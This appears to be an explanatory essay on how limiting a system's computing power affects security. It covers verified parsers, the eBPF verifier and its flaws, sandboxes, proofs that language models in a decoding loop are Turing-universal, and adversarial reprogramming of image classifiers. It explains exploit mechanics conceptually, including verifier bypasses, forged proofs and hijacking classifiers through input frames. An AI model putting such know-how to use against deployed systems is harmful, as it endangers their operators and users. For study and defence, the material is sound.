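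LangSec researchers also want a program to recognise the complete input before acting on any of it. The image decoder that NSO attacked in BLASTPASS detected that its tables were invalid only after they had damaged memory.

Microsoft uses a tool called EverParse to build this kind of checking into Windows. An engineer describes a message format, and EverParse generates C code that checks messages against the description, along with a proof about that code. According to Ramananandro, one of the tool's developers, the proof shows that the code uses memory safely, that its arithmetic never overflows, that it does what the description specifies, and that it never fetches the same data twice. If it did fetch data twice, a sender who shares memory with the recipient could change a value just after the program had checked it.

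Swamy, Ramananandro and Rastogi (2022) report in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* that generated code had replaced handwritten code for nearly 100 kinds of message in the Windows kernel. Most belong to Hyper-V, which runs several virtual computers on one physical machine and has to be designed on the assumption that some of them are hostile. According to slides from the IETF, which develops internet standards, the descriptions of the message formats total about 6,000 lines. EverParse, the tool that generates the code, turned them into 30,000 lines of C and verified them in 82 seconds. That is very fast, though it leaves out the work of building the tool and writing the descriptions.

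The proof covers only how the program checks a message, so a separate argument is needed for what the program does after accepting one. NSO exploited a counter that wrapped round, the kind of error that a proof of safe arithmetic rules out. But JBIG2 lets an image combine shapes with AND and XOR, so even a perfect checker would accept a valid file that used these operations as logic gates.

### Languages in which every program stops

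Some designers restrict programs as well as data. In a total language, every program halts on every input. One way to ensure this is to allow only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Such a loop can calculate the factorial of n by starting with 1 and multiplying it by each whole number from 1 to n, which takes n repetitions.

The Collatz rule, which halves even numbers and turns an odd x into 3x + 1, is more awkward. An ordinary program would apply the rule until it reached 1, but a total language doesn't allow open-ended loops. The programmer has to choose a maximum number of steps, and nobody knows a formula that is certain to give a high enough maximum for every starting number. The program is therefore guaranteed to stop, but it may stop before reaching 1. With a maximum of 100 steps, it works for 6, which takes eight steps (6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1), but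 not for 27, which takes 111.

A total language also can't contain its own interpreter, a program that runs any other program in the language. To see why, number all the programs that take and return a whole number as P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on. Suppose the language could express an interpreter I, where I(k, n) is the result of running Pₖ on n. It could then also express this program:

d(n) = I(n, n) + 1

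Since d is in the language, it has a number, k. Running it on k gives d(k) = Pₖ(k) + 1. But Pₖ is d, so d(k) = d(k) + 1, which is impossible because d always returns a number. So a designer who chooses a total language cannot write an interpreter for that language within it.

*Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists what people can hope to prove about programs when a language is deliberately limited, including that they stop, that they use limited resources and that two of them are equivalent. Totality, which means that every program stops, guarantees only the first of these. For any ordinary program M, one can write a total program that takes a number t, simulates M for t steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if not. A general method for telling whether such a program ever outputs 1, or whether it is equivalent to one that always outputs 0, would solve the halting problem. These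 questions can be decided in general only for languages with much tighter limits than totality.

Even the guarantee of stopping may have little practical value. On the forum Hacker News, readers of *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* discussed Dhall, a total language for configuration files. Dhall can express the Ackermann function, which is defined by three rules:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)
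- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))

The Ackermann function A grows so fast that although A(2, 3) is 9 and A(3, 3) is 61, A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. A configuration file that computes A(10, 10) would provably finish, but it would take longer than the sun will last. Running a program in any language and cutting it off after a second is an easier way to stop it from running too long. One reader replied that guaranteed termination still matters because it makes other proofs possible, but conceded that those proofs may not be practical.

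### How Linux checks programs before running them

A Linux system called eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or measure performance. A faulty program in the kernel could crash the machine or expose everything on it, so a verifier checks each one before it runs.

*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes what the verifier tries to guarantee. An eBPF program must finish, stay within the memory it is allowed to use, treat each piece of data as the right type, and release any memory or locks it has taken. It must not reveal kernel addresses to ordinary programs. It may hold only one lock at a time, so that two programs can't each wait forever for a lock the other holds.

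The verifier works through the program without real data, recording the range of values each register could hold. *eBPF verifier*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives the example of a byte read from a network packet, which lies between 0 and 255 and so is at most 3,570 after being multiplied by 14. If the program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier follows both branches, recording a minimum of 9 for that number on one and a maximum of 8 on the other. It does not repeat a check when it reaches an instruction in a situation that an earlier check already covers.

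Rice's theorem doesn't rule out the verifier, because the verifier may reject any program it can't prove safe. To ensure that programs terminate, it examines at most a fixed number of instructions and rejects the program if any path remains unfinished, so it rejects some programs just for being too large.

It also rejects safe programs because it tracks each number separately. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte space. The first takes n bytes, and the program limits the second to the remaining 800 − n bytes.

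| Quantity | True value | Range the verifier works out |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the second record | n | 0 to 800 |
| Maximum length of the second record | 800 − n | 0 to 800 |
| Latest possible end | 800 | 0 to 1,600 |

The second record can never go past byte 800, because a later start always means a shorter length. But the verifier no longer tracks how start and length are related, so it adds the largest start to the largest length and rejects the program. Dullien's static analysers failed in a similar way when they merged records and allowed combinations that could never happen.

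Programmers often have to rewrite safe code because the verifier rejects it. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) gives the example of BMC, which conceptually needs two programs, one for incoming and one for outgoing traffic. Its developers split it into seven to stay within the verifier's limits. Many other programs pass only if the compiler optimises them into the particular form the verifier accepts.

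### When the verifier is wrong

The verifier can make much more serious errors than needlessly rejecting a program. One such error, CVE-2022-23222, involved a kernel function that returns a memory address, or 0 if none is available. A program is supposed to check for 0 before doing arithmetic on the result. The verifier enforced this with a list of address types on which it forbade arithmetic, and allowed arithmetic on every other type. Linux 5.8 introduced a new type and nobody added it to the list, so the verifier allowed arithmetic on it without a check for 0.

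As a result, a program could copy the returned value, add 1 to the copy, and then check whether the original was 0. If it was, the verifier recorded the copy as 0 too, although its real value was 1. The verifier would also record any multiple of the copy as 0, whatever its real size, so an attacker could use the mismatch to reach memory that the verifier was supposed to protect. The verifier's model of the program no longer matched the program itself, as in the attacks on proofs that Vanegue described.

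*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,766 eBPF flaws from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 520 were in the verifier and 222 were in the compiler that turns approved programs into machine code. Another 1,851, about two-thirds of the total, were in the runtime, the kernel code that supports a program while it runs. A program that passes the verifier may still call a faulty kernel function, or run at the same time as something that interferes with it.

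About 88% of the entries come from corrections to the Linux code and only 197 from the public database of vulnerabilities, so these figures are not a count of break-ins. Chen and colleagues classified the records partly by automatic rules, and found the final set about 97% accurate when they checked a sample. The figures also do not include the number of unsafe programs the verifier correctly stopped, which is needed to judge its overall value.

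Some unsafe programs pass the verifier because its rules allow them. *Heimdall* (2026) presents nine classes of bug that get past it. In one, a monitoring program copies memory it never filled in, revealing the location of the kernel's code, which Linux randomises to hinder attackers. The verifier permits this for programs with a certain privilege. *BeePL* (2025) says that the eBPF community has understood safety only implicitly. Without a written specification, it can be hard to tell whether the verifier accepted a program by mistake or by design.

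### Proofs about the checker

Two recent projects let users supply the missing proof for safe programs that the verifier would otherwise reject, an idea that goes back to Necula's proof-carrying code. When the verifier can't show that a program is safe, it outputs the condition that would make the program unsafe. A separate tool outside the kernel then tries to prove that this condition is impossible, and the kernel checks the proof. For the program with the 800-byte space, a proof of 33 steps and 852 bytes is enough, and its central step is that n + (800 − n) = 800.

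This lets Linux accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject, but the kernel now takes proofs from untrusted users, so its safety depends on the proof checker. The checker in one of these projects, BCF, had about 5,000 lines of C. When Cai and colleagues began to formalise it, they found 13 bugs. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, and for some steps it accepted the user's conclusion without checking it. The team forged proofs that would have let arbitrary unsafe programs through.

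The researchers wrote a replacement called Keel and proved that it accepts a proof only if the unsafe condition is impossible. They also proved that it uses memory safely and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. In the kernel, Keel runs about 1.3 times as fast as the checker it replaces. But its guarantee depends on the correctness of the verifier that generates the condition, the C compiler, the tool that prints Keel as C, and the researchers' formal descriptions of arithmetic, C and the kernel's own functions. If the verifier generates the wrong condition, Keel can accept a valid proof of something irrelevant to safety.

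The best-known correctness proof for an entire operating-system kernel is the one for seL4. Its developers reported in 2009 that they had proved about 8,700 lines of C correct against a specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code, and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written assembly were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but a hardware defect such as Rowhammer, which changes bits in memory, would still violate the hardware assumption. Linux has tens of millions of lines, so nobody could verify all of it at that rate.

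### Free computation with little authority

Sandboxes leave a program free to compute but restrict its access to everything outside it. WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in browsers, is a common example. Each program gets its own block of memory, and the browser prevents it from reading or writing anywhere else. To open a file or a network connection, the program has to call a function supplied by the surrounding page, so it can't use the network if the page supplies no function for that.

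*v86 exploration* (Willison, 2026) examines an entire operating system restricted in this way, a copy of Linux running inside a browser with 39 MB of memory. It had three programs for fetching web pages, but they couldn't reach the internet because nobody had configured a relay to connect them.

Gwern Branwen, writing about the dangers of accidental computers, calls Turing completeness an escape hatch from a small, predictable system to one that could do anything. The main objection, raised by a reader on Hacker News, is that being Turing-complete does not let a program write to a disk or talk to the internet. Another reader pointed out that Notepad++, a text editor, can run arbitrary programs through repeated search and replace, but this only changes the text. A program that unpacks ZIP archives can be dangerous without being Turing-complete, because it writes files to disk. One reader thought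 it would be easier to write a secure interpreter for Brainfuck, a tiny Turing-complete language that can only read and write text, than a secure ZIP unpacker.

The objection is right about what Turing completeness means, but other readers argued that it is too reassuring in practice. Many programs have far more authority than their task requires. A program that only needs to process private data may also have internet access because its maker wants to collect usage statistics or show ads. An attacker who takes control of it can then read the data and send it out. Computation inside the program can also make an attack more reliable, as it did in FORCEDENTRY.

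Sandboxes also have software faults, and NSO's attack went on to break out of one. The hardware underneath has faults too. Branwen notes that a script in a web page could use Rowhammer to attack the memory chips without escaping the browser, and Spectre let programs infer secrets from the timing of the cache. The sandbox may enforce all its rules correctly during such an attack, because the rules are written for ideal hardware that doesn't leak information or corrupt neighbouring memory.

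A sandbox makes an exploit harder because the attacker usually needs another fault to get out. It works best when the program inside has little authority. If the page gives the program a function that sends e-mail, the program can misuse that function without breaking the sandbox.

### DARPA's attempt to remove weird machines

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has funded a broader attempt to prevent unplanned computation. Its programme, Hardening Development Toolchains Against Emergent Execution Engines (HARDEN), uses the formal term "emergent execution" for what happens in a weird machine. According to DARPA's *HARDEN*, the aim is to create tools that help developers anticipate, isolate and mitigate such behaviour throughout a program's life. A tool might, for example, warn a programmer that individually harmless features could together let an attacker perform computations.

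DARPA (2022) announced the teams in October 2022. There were eight, according to the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), which led one of them. Another team included Narf Industries, whose partnership won a $6.3 million contract to develop formal models of emergent behaviour, according to Michael Locasto's *Narf Investigates New Methods of Detecting Emergent Behavior*. Locasto had written *Exploit Programming* with Bratus more than a decade earlier. The programme was to last 48 months, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Announces Teams Selected for Cybersecurity Hardening Program* (2022), so it should have ended around October 2026.

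DARPA's page on the programme lists its aims but no results, so it doesn't show how many weird machines the tools can find or how often they raise false alarms. Individual teams may have published their own work.

The programme also starts from DARPA's claim that attackers' chains of unintended behaviour are robust and carry over between products from different vendors. Recent cases only partly support this. Return-oriented programming did carry over from x86 to SPARC, but BLASTPASS seemed to work on only a narrow range of iOS versions, and the attackers who targeted Samsung phones had to prepare for seven versions of one library. The general method may carry over even if each exploit needs a lot of adjustment.

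### Which limits held

| Limit | Result | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSS as a weak language | Did not last | Maintainers refuse powerful features | Less useful web pages |
| EverParse's message checks | No failure in the published accounts | The format descriptions are right | Describing every format |
| A total language | Every program stops | The language's own software is correct | No interpreter for itself |
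| The eBPF verifier | Let some unsafe programs through | The verifier and the kernel code it relies on are correct | Rejected safe programs |
| seL4's proof | Holds under its stated assumptions | The hardware works as described | About 20 person-years |
| Sandboxes | Attackers have escaped from some | The sandbox and hardware have no usable fault | Programs can do less |

Most of the evidence for EverParse comes from its own developers, and its proof is stronger evidence than the absence of reported failures. seL4's proof is also the main reason for confidence in it. Both proofs were feasible because engineers could state exactly what the software had to do, and because the software was small or a tool could generate it.

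Several of the failures followed a change that made the system more useful. CSS gained conditionals, and Linux gained a new type of address. Keel's designers planned for such changes by storing its rules for rewriting formulas as data, so each new rule needs its own proof but the whole checker doesn't have to be proved correct again. EverParse generates a new checker and proof when an engineer changes a format's description. The eBPF verifier had no comparable safeguard in 2022, and it allowed arithmetic on the new type of address because its programmers had forgotten to add that type to the forbidden list.

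## Proofs that language models can run any program

Most proofs about language models show how much a model could compute if someone gave it the right input, whereas the proofs that come with EverParse and seL4 show what software cannot do. The results for language models depend on whether the model can read its own output, because it can compute much more when it does.

### Text as memory

A language model takes a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a reply, a program picks one token, adds it to the end of the string and runs the model again. This loop, called autoregressive decoding, ends when the model produces a stop token or the reply reaches a maximum length. If the program always picks the most likely token, the same input always leads to the same reply.

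The model's weights stay the same throughout, so the results of one pass can affect later choices only through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. Suppose a ball starts under one of five cups and the input lists a thousand swaps. A person with a pencil can note the ball's position after each swap, and then needs only the latest position and the next swap. A model can do the same if it is allowed to write intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Without them, it has to work out the combined effect of all thousand swaps in a single pass.

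### What a single pass can do

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates every token's list with information from earlier tokens, which it gathers through a mechanism called attention. A longer input gives each layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add layers. For this reason, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, compare transformers to circuits of fixed depth rather than to machines that read a string one symbol at a time.

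If a transformer's numbers have realistic precision, a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. The summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) gives a similar upper bound in terms of logic, which is first-order logic with majority quantifiers. This means that one fixed formula, built from phrases such as "every position", "some position" and "most positions", can express whatever a single pass decides.

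A transformer that answers at once can still do some things that no finite-state machine can, such as telling whether a string of any length has more 1s than 0s. But it probably can't keep track of five cups through any number of swaps. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, every such transformer will fail when the list of swaps gets long enough, and adding layers would only postpone the failure. Under similar conjectures, the same is true of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

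### How power grows with the number of steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the intermediate tokens add. Let n be the length of the input and t the number of intermediate tokens, which may depend on n. CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t such tokens, and TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors on the right, the result is:

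TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left side means that t tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, and the right side means that they can't do more than a Turing machine could in roughly t² steps. The table gives the consequences, using an input of 1,000 tokens as an example.

| Intermediate tokens | Example | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
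| log n | 10 | Only problems that need a logarithmic amount of memory |
| n | 1,000 | Everything a finite-state machine can, including the cups, but nothing that needs much more memory than the input takes up |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens would help.

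The proof of the left side uses a transformer in which each token records one step of a Turing machine, giving the symbol written, the new state and the direction of the move. There is no tape, so the transformer has to reconstruct the symbol under the head before each step. It computes the head's position from all the moves so far, then finds the last token written when the head was in the same place.

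Attention computes averages rather than sums, so position 2 appears as 2/4 after four steps and as 2/8 after eight. To make the two match, Merrill and Sabharwal store a second number with each, 1/4 and 1/8. The pairs (2/4, 1/4) and (2/8, 1/8) both have the ratio 2 to 1, so rescaling them to a standard length makes them identical. Transformers already have a similar rescaling step, called layer normalisation, though the proof needs a slightly more flexible version than the usual one. The proof also needs an idealised form of attention that gives weight only to the best matches.

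The proof establishes that suitable weights exist. Whether training would ever find them is a separate question.

The gap between t and t² in the formula left it unclear whether a small increase in the number of tokens always helps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that it does. For any reasonable r(n) that is at least n, and any ε above zero:

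CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

For example, some problem can be solved with about n^1.01 tokens but not with about n. Theorems like this about Turing machines are usually proved by building a machine that reads another machine's description and does the opposite of what that machine does, much like the program D in the halting problem. Le and colleagues saw no natural way for one transformer to read and run the description of another, so they used padding instead.

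The proof starts from a crude fact: t⁹ tokens can solve more problems than t tokens, which follows from the comparison with Turing machines. Now suppose that r^(1+ε) tokens could solve no more problems than r tokens. Adding dummy symbols to the end of an input makes it longer, so the same number of tokens becomes smaller relative to the input's length. The supposed equality then also covers r^(1+2ε) tokens. Repeating this step eventually implies that t⁹ tokens can solve no more problems than t, which is false. The theorem guarantees that a lower cap on tokens makes some problem unsolvable, but it doesn't identify one that anyone cares about.

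A language model can also compute intermediate steps without writing them out as tokens. In a looped transformer, the same layers run several times before the model writes anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews results on such models. Given as many rounds as a chain of thought has steps, they can carry out every deterministic computation that the chain of thought can, and when that number is logarithmic, they can do strictly more. The important quantity is how many times the layers run in sequence.

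### One transformer with a prompt for every function

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem allows a different transformer for each problem, but companies train one model and give it different prompts. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved a theorem about that arrangement. There is one finite transformer such that every computable function φ has a prompt π that makes the transformer compute φ. For every input x:

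readout(generate(π · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

Here "tokenize" turns the input into tokens, "generate" runs the decoding loop until it stops, and "readout" extracts the answer from the transformer's full output. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input.

The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. The machine can move left or right on either tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current cell, or halt. A blank cell contains 0, so to tell blanks from data the machine stores an input of 0 as 10 and an input of 1 as 11. This program changes a one-digit input to the opposite digit:

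1. Move one cell to the right.
2. If the cell holds 1, go to instruction 5.
3. Write 1.
4. Halt.
5. Write 0.
6. Halt.

If the input is 0, the tape starts as 10. The machine moves to the second cell, finds a 0, writes 1 and halts with 11, which stands for 1. The transformer runs such a program by writing a record of each step and reading these records to restore the machine's state. A computation that takes an ordinary Turing machine t steps takes the transformer about t × log t tokens, so the single transformer is almost as efficient as one built for that computation.

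Qiu and colleagues ruled out three ways the theorem could be trivial. The transformer can't have memorised every function, because there are infinitely many and it is finite. A finite prompt also can't list the answers to infinitely many inputs. And "tokenize" and "readout" can't be doing most of the computation, because they take time proportional only to the length of the input and the answer, while many functions take much longer to compute.

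Qiu and colleagues constructed this transformer's weights, rather than training them, so that it would execute the machine's instructions. It couldn't answer a question in English. They also assumed exact arithmetic and, like Merrill and Sabharwal, an idealised form of attention. Their theorem shows that the transformer design is flexible enough to include a universal machine, but it doesn't imply that any commercial model has a prompt for every computable function.

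### A universal rule table in Llama 4

Other proofs start with existing models. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) pointed out that a deterministic model with a limited input length is only a finite automaton. He connected a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory and showed that the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine. But ordinary software parsed the model's output and managed the memory, so some of the computing happened outside the model, as he and two colleagues later acknowledged.

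Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed most of that software by using a Lag system, a close relative of the tag systems Cook used for Rule 110. Unlike a tag system, a Lag system looks at several symbols at the front of the string at each step and deletes only one.

The strings in the following example show how a Lag system might store a Turing machine's tape, with a capital letter marking the position of the head. The system reads the first two letters, deletes the first and adds it to the end. The added letter is a capital if the second letter was a capital, and lower case otherwise.

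| Letters read | Letter added | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | abCd |
| a, b | a | bCda |
| b, C | B | CdaB |
| C, d | c | daBc |

After three steps, the string has rotated and the head has moved one place to the left, from c to b. Moving right is much harder because a symbol can be compared only with its right-hand neighbour, so several kinds of marker have to travel around the string many times. On a string of 100 symbols, a Turing machine step to the left takes 200 steps of the Lag system, and a step to the right takes 980,400.

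A few rules add two symbols instead of one, which lets the string grow. Without them, the system would have only as much memory as it started with.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) reduced the number of rules from 2,027 to 1,857, over an alphabet of 249 symbols. Only 14 of the rules add two symbols. The system simulates a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, designed by Neary and Woods.

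To run this system on a language model, a program keeps the string and calls the model once per step. Each call contains a fixed system prompt, which lists all 1,857 rules, followed by the two symbols at the front of the string. The model outputs one or two symbols and a stop token. The program adds the symbols to the back of the string and moves one place along the string. Each symbol is written as a pair of ordinary tokens.

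In 2024, Schuurmans and colleagues found a suitable prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google later withdrew the version used in the follow-up work, so nobody else could check the result. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore repeated the work with a Llama 4 model from Meta, whose weights anyone can download. They found their prompt by automated trial and error, revising it based on the rules the model got wrong. With the final prompt, the model gave the right reply for every rule.

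This finite test supports a conclusion about computations of any length because the model only ever receives the system prompt and one of 1,857 pairs of symbols, and it always gives the same reply to the same pair. Checking every pair therefore leaves no case untested, and few other claims about the behaviour of a large language model have such complete support.

The guarantee depends on deterministic decoding. If a model sampled its replies and made one mistake in every million calls, it would have about a 38% chance of completing a single step to the right on a string of 100 symbols without an error. Even with perfect replies, the step would take eleven days at one call a second.

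### Untrained networks and the learned codebook

Lewandowski and colleagues then tried untrained networks with frozen random weights. Instead of a system prompt, they used a codebook, which assigns each symbol of the Lag system a list of numbers. To apply a rule, they fed the lists for two symbols into the network and took the codebook entry closest to its output as the reply. They trained the codebook until the network applied every rule correctly.

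The experiments covered three kinds of network with 30 random initialisations. One used attention, as transformers do. Another was recurrent, which means it read symbols in order and kept an internal state. The third, called "meta", adjusted a small linear network as it read. Each kind had its own minimum size, below which the search for a codebook failed. Some kinds succeeded with lists shorter than 64 numbers, and at 64 every run of all three kinds succeeded. The search was limited to 20,000 rounds of training, but some runs needed only about 1,000. These networks are far smaller than commercial models.

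Lewandowski and colleagues conclude from this that training doesn't give a language model its expressiveness, since an untrained network in the decoding loop can already compute anything, given the right codebook. Training adds programmability, because a person can direct a trained model in English instead of searching for a codebook.

### How much of the result belongs to the loop

The 2024 paper by Schuurmans and colleagues provides the main evidence against a strong reading of this conclusion. It proves that a plain lookup table can replace the model. A table that lists one or two output symbols for each pair of input symbols can simulate any Turing machine when run in the same loop, though it has no layers, attention or language ability. Llama 4 passes the test by finding the right rule in a list and copying out the answer, which a table can also do.

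The loop matters because it provides memory. In *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, Garrison (2024) argues that a system needs only two abilities for universal computation: to keep updating a state and to read its own history reliably. The string in the loop provides both. The loop is universal only with the right rules, which fit in a short file. If the only rule is to move the front symbol to the back, the string just cycles forever.

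This loop also differs from a chatbot's, in which the model reads the most recent text and continues it. Here the model reads from the front of a string that may be far longer than its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, and the program adds the reply to the end of the string. Schuurmans and colleagues admit that this may seem peculiar, since nobody trained the model to predict a symbol that doesn't directly follow the text it has read.

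Lewandowski and colleagues correctly say that they use no external memory beyond the string itself, but the string is an unlimited memory outside the model, and a separate program manages it. Without that program, the same Llama 4 model is a finite automaton, a limit of language models that Schuurmans had pointed out in 2023. Its theoretical computing power therefore depends on the software around it.

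### How much of the work the codebook does

A further problem with the random networks is that the rules must have come from the codebook. Training made the codebook satisfy every rule in the table, while the network stayed as random as it was at the start. The codebook also has room for the entire table. Each of the 1,857 rules selects one of 249 symbols, which takes about eight bits, so a complete record of the rules takes about 15,000 bits. The codebook's 249 lists of 64 numbers contain 15,936 numbers in all, and each number can hold more than one bit.

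The network combines two symbols into a reply, which the codebook can't do because it handles each symbol separately. The network's way of combining them is fixed and arbitrary, but the codebook supplies lists for which it happens to follow the rules. The codebook doesn't run the program. It is finished before the computation begins and only translates symbols one at a time, so it would pass the check that Qiu and colleagues applied to their own "tokenize" and "readout". Cook's proof for Rule 110 also needed a carefully prepared encoding.

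Another experiment led to a similar finding with the same qualification. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) examines whether transformers merely learn certain skills quickly or have them in some form before training. The experimenters froze a random transformer and trained only the layers that translate tokens into numbers and back. It could then add decimal numbers, check whether brackets balance and even generate some text. So a random network contains many useful functions, provided that someone can choose the encoding.

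Neither experiment shows how special the networks are. A useful comparison would be to train a codebook for something much simpler, such as one fixed formula that mixes two lists of numbers. If that worked too, the result would show that almost any way of combining two symbols can be made universal by choosing suitable symbols, and we would learn very little about neural networks from it.

### Does training add only programmability?

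The experiments support the claim that universality doesn't come from training on human text, but the claim that training leaves expressiveness unchanged is harder to accept.

The comparison is uneven because Llama 4 received ordinary tokens, which any user could type, while the random networks received specially trained lists of numbers. These lists replaced the part of a language model that turns tokens into numbers. Nobody has shown that a user could make an untrained network run any program by typing tokens. Whether the two kinds of network are equally expressive may therefore depend on which inputs are allowed.

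Universality is also a very coarse measure, because two systems count as equally expressive if both can eventually run any program, even if one needs a second and the other a century. A trained model computes very different functions from an untrained one in a single pass or within a few hundred tokens. The hierarchy that Le and colleagues proved shows that limits on the number of steps matter.

Lewandowski and colleagues also claim that reported failures of language models, for example at planning or logic, can't be due to inherent computational limits, and attribute them to prompts that don't elicit the right computation. In principle, a suitable prompt and starting string exist for every computable task. But to make Llama 4 plan a journey this way, someone would have to write a planning program, encode it for a Turing machine with 15 states and call the model an enormous number of times.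 Llama 4 would only be looking up symbols, and the planning would come from the program. The proof therefore doesn't contradict researchers who doubt that language models can plan, because they are talking about what a model does with a description of the journey.

The 2026 paper illustrates why the distinction between expressiveness and programmability is still useful. Llama 4 and the random networks can all run the same 1,857 rules. The team could program Llama 4 with a text that a person can read, but they had to train a new codebook for each random network.

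### Limits on steps and memory

Without a limit on the number of steps, the halting problem applies to the Llama 4 system as it does to any universal machine. A designer who wants a less expressive component can set a fixed maximum, which guarantees that the system stops. A lower maximum also puts some problems out of reach.

Limiting memory also helps. If the string can't grow, the system is no longer universal, and a model with only its context window for memory is a finite automaton, though in practice an enormous one. With a context window of 256,000 tokens, an example Kolaitis and Sengupta give, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible contexts has more than a million digits. Nobody could check them one by one the way Lewandowski and colleagues checked their 1,857 pairs.

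These limits have to apply to the whole system. A cap on the length of each reply wouldn't affect the Lag system, since each of its replies is only a few tokens long. A parcel service's chatbot that limits its answers to 50 tokens but accepts any number of questions could in principle serve as the rule table for a user whose own computer stores the string. The user would gain nothing, since they already have a computer. But if the operator's software runs the loop, for example by letting the model save notes in a file and call itself again, then the operator supplies the memory and the steps, and may also have given the model authority over customer records.

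Training a model for one task doesn't by itself impose any such limit, though it could in an extreme case. A model that gave the same apology in reply to every possible input would compute nothing, whatever the prompt or codebook. But ordinary training only rewards good replies to the examples in the training data, and nobody checks the model on every other input. Random networks can run the Lag system without having learned anything about it, so there is no reason to expect a model to lose this ability just because its training examples are all about parcels.

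## Experiments that put trained networks to unplanned uses

Even an untrained network can run any program, given a suitable codebook, but this reveals little about what people can get out of the networks they use. A more practical test is to try to make a network trained for one task do another. Experimenters have often managed this since 2018, but it isn't always clear where the new ability came from. The network may have learned features that happen to suit the new task, or it may already have had the whole ability. Alternatively, the person who reprogrammed it may have supplied most of the computation and gained little from the network.

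### Image classifiers that counted squares

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made six image classifiers count squares without changing their weights. The classifiers had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

Each counting picture was 36 pixels wide and contained between one and ten white squares. The experimenters placed it in the centre of a frame of coloured noise 299 pixels wide, using the same frame for every picture. They then translated the classifier's answer with a fixed list, in which the first ten ImageNet categories stood for the numbers one to ten. "White shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. If f is the original classifier, the new function is

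g(x) = h_out(f(h_in(x)))

where h_in puts the picture x in its frame and h_out translates the label.

The frame acts as the program. To find it, Elsayed and colleagues ran labelled pictures through the network, calculated how each pixel of the frame should change to make the right label more likely, and adjusted the frame slightly. They repeated this up to 100,000 times for the counting task. The search requires access to the network's weights, but using the finished frame takes almost no extra computation.

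They also made the classifiers recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST set and sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 set into ten categories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For digits and photographs, random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Network | Counting | Digits | Photographs | Digits with shuffled pixels | Digits, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
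| Inception V3 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 69.1 | 97.1 | 45.4 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 66.8 | 97.2 | 18.6 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 67.2 | 96.8 | 11.4 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 62.1 | 96.9 | 10.3 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 96.8 | 17.6 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 58.6 | 97.2 | 93.3 |

The experimenters shuffled the pixels of every digit in the same way, so that the pictures no longer looked like anything. Accuracy barely changed, so the networks can't have relied on features that digits share with photographs, such as curved edges.

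Training a classifier on deliberately misleading images is a common defence that makes it harder to fool with small changes to a picture. But a version of Inception V3 trained this way was just as easy to reprogram, at 97.5%.

This method couldn't reprogram a purely linear model. If the output were a weighted sum of all the pixels, the frame would add the same constant whatever picture was in the centre. That could push the answer towards one label but couldn't change how the model processed the picture. Real networks contain nonlinear units, which may, for example, pass on a positive input but output zero for a negative one. A frame that lowers such a unit's input far enough keeps its output at zero, so the frame can determine which units help process the picture.

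Elsayed and colleagues compared their method to a weird machine, though they noted that the attacker gets no access to the computer that runs the network. The comparison holds only in the looser sense of the term, because a reprogrammed classifier never enters a weird state. It applies the same weights in the same order as before. Reprogramming also gives it no new authority, since it can still only output one of 1,000 labels.

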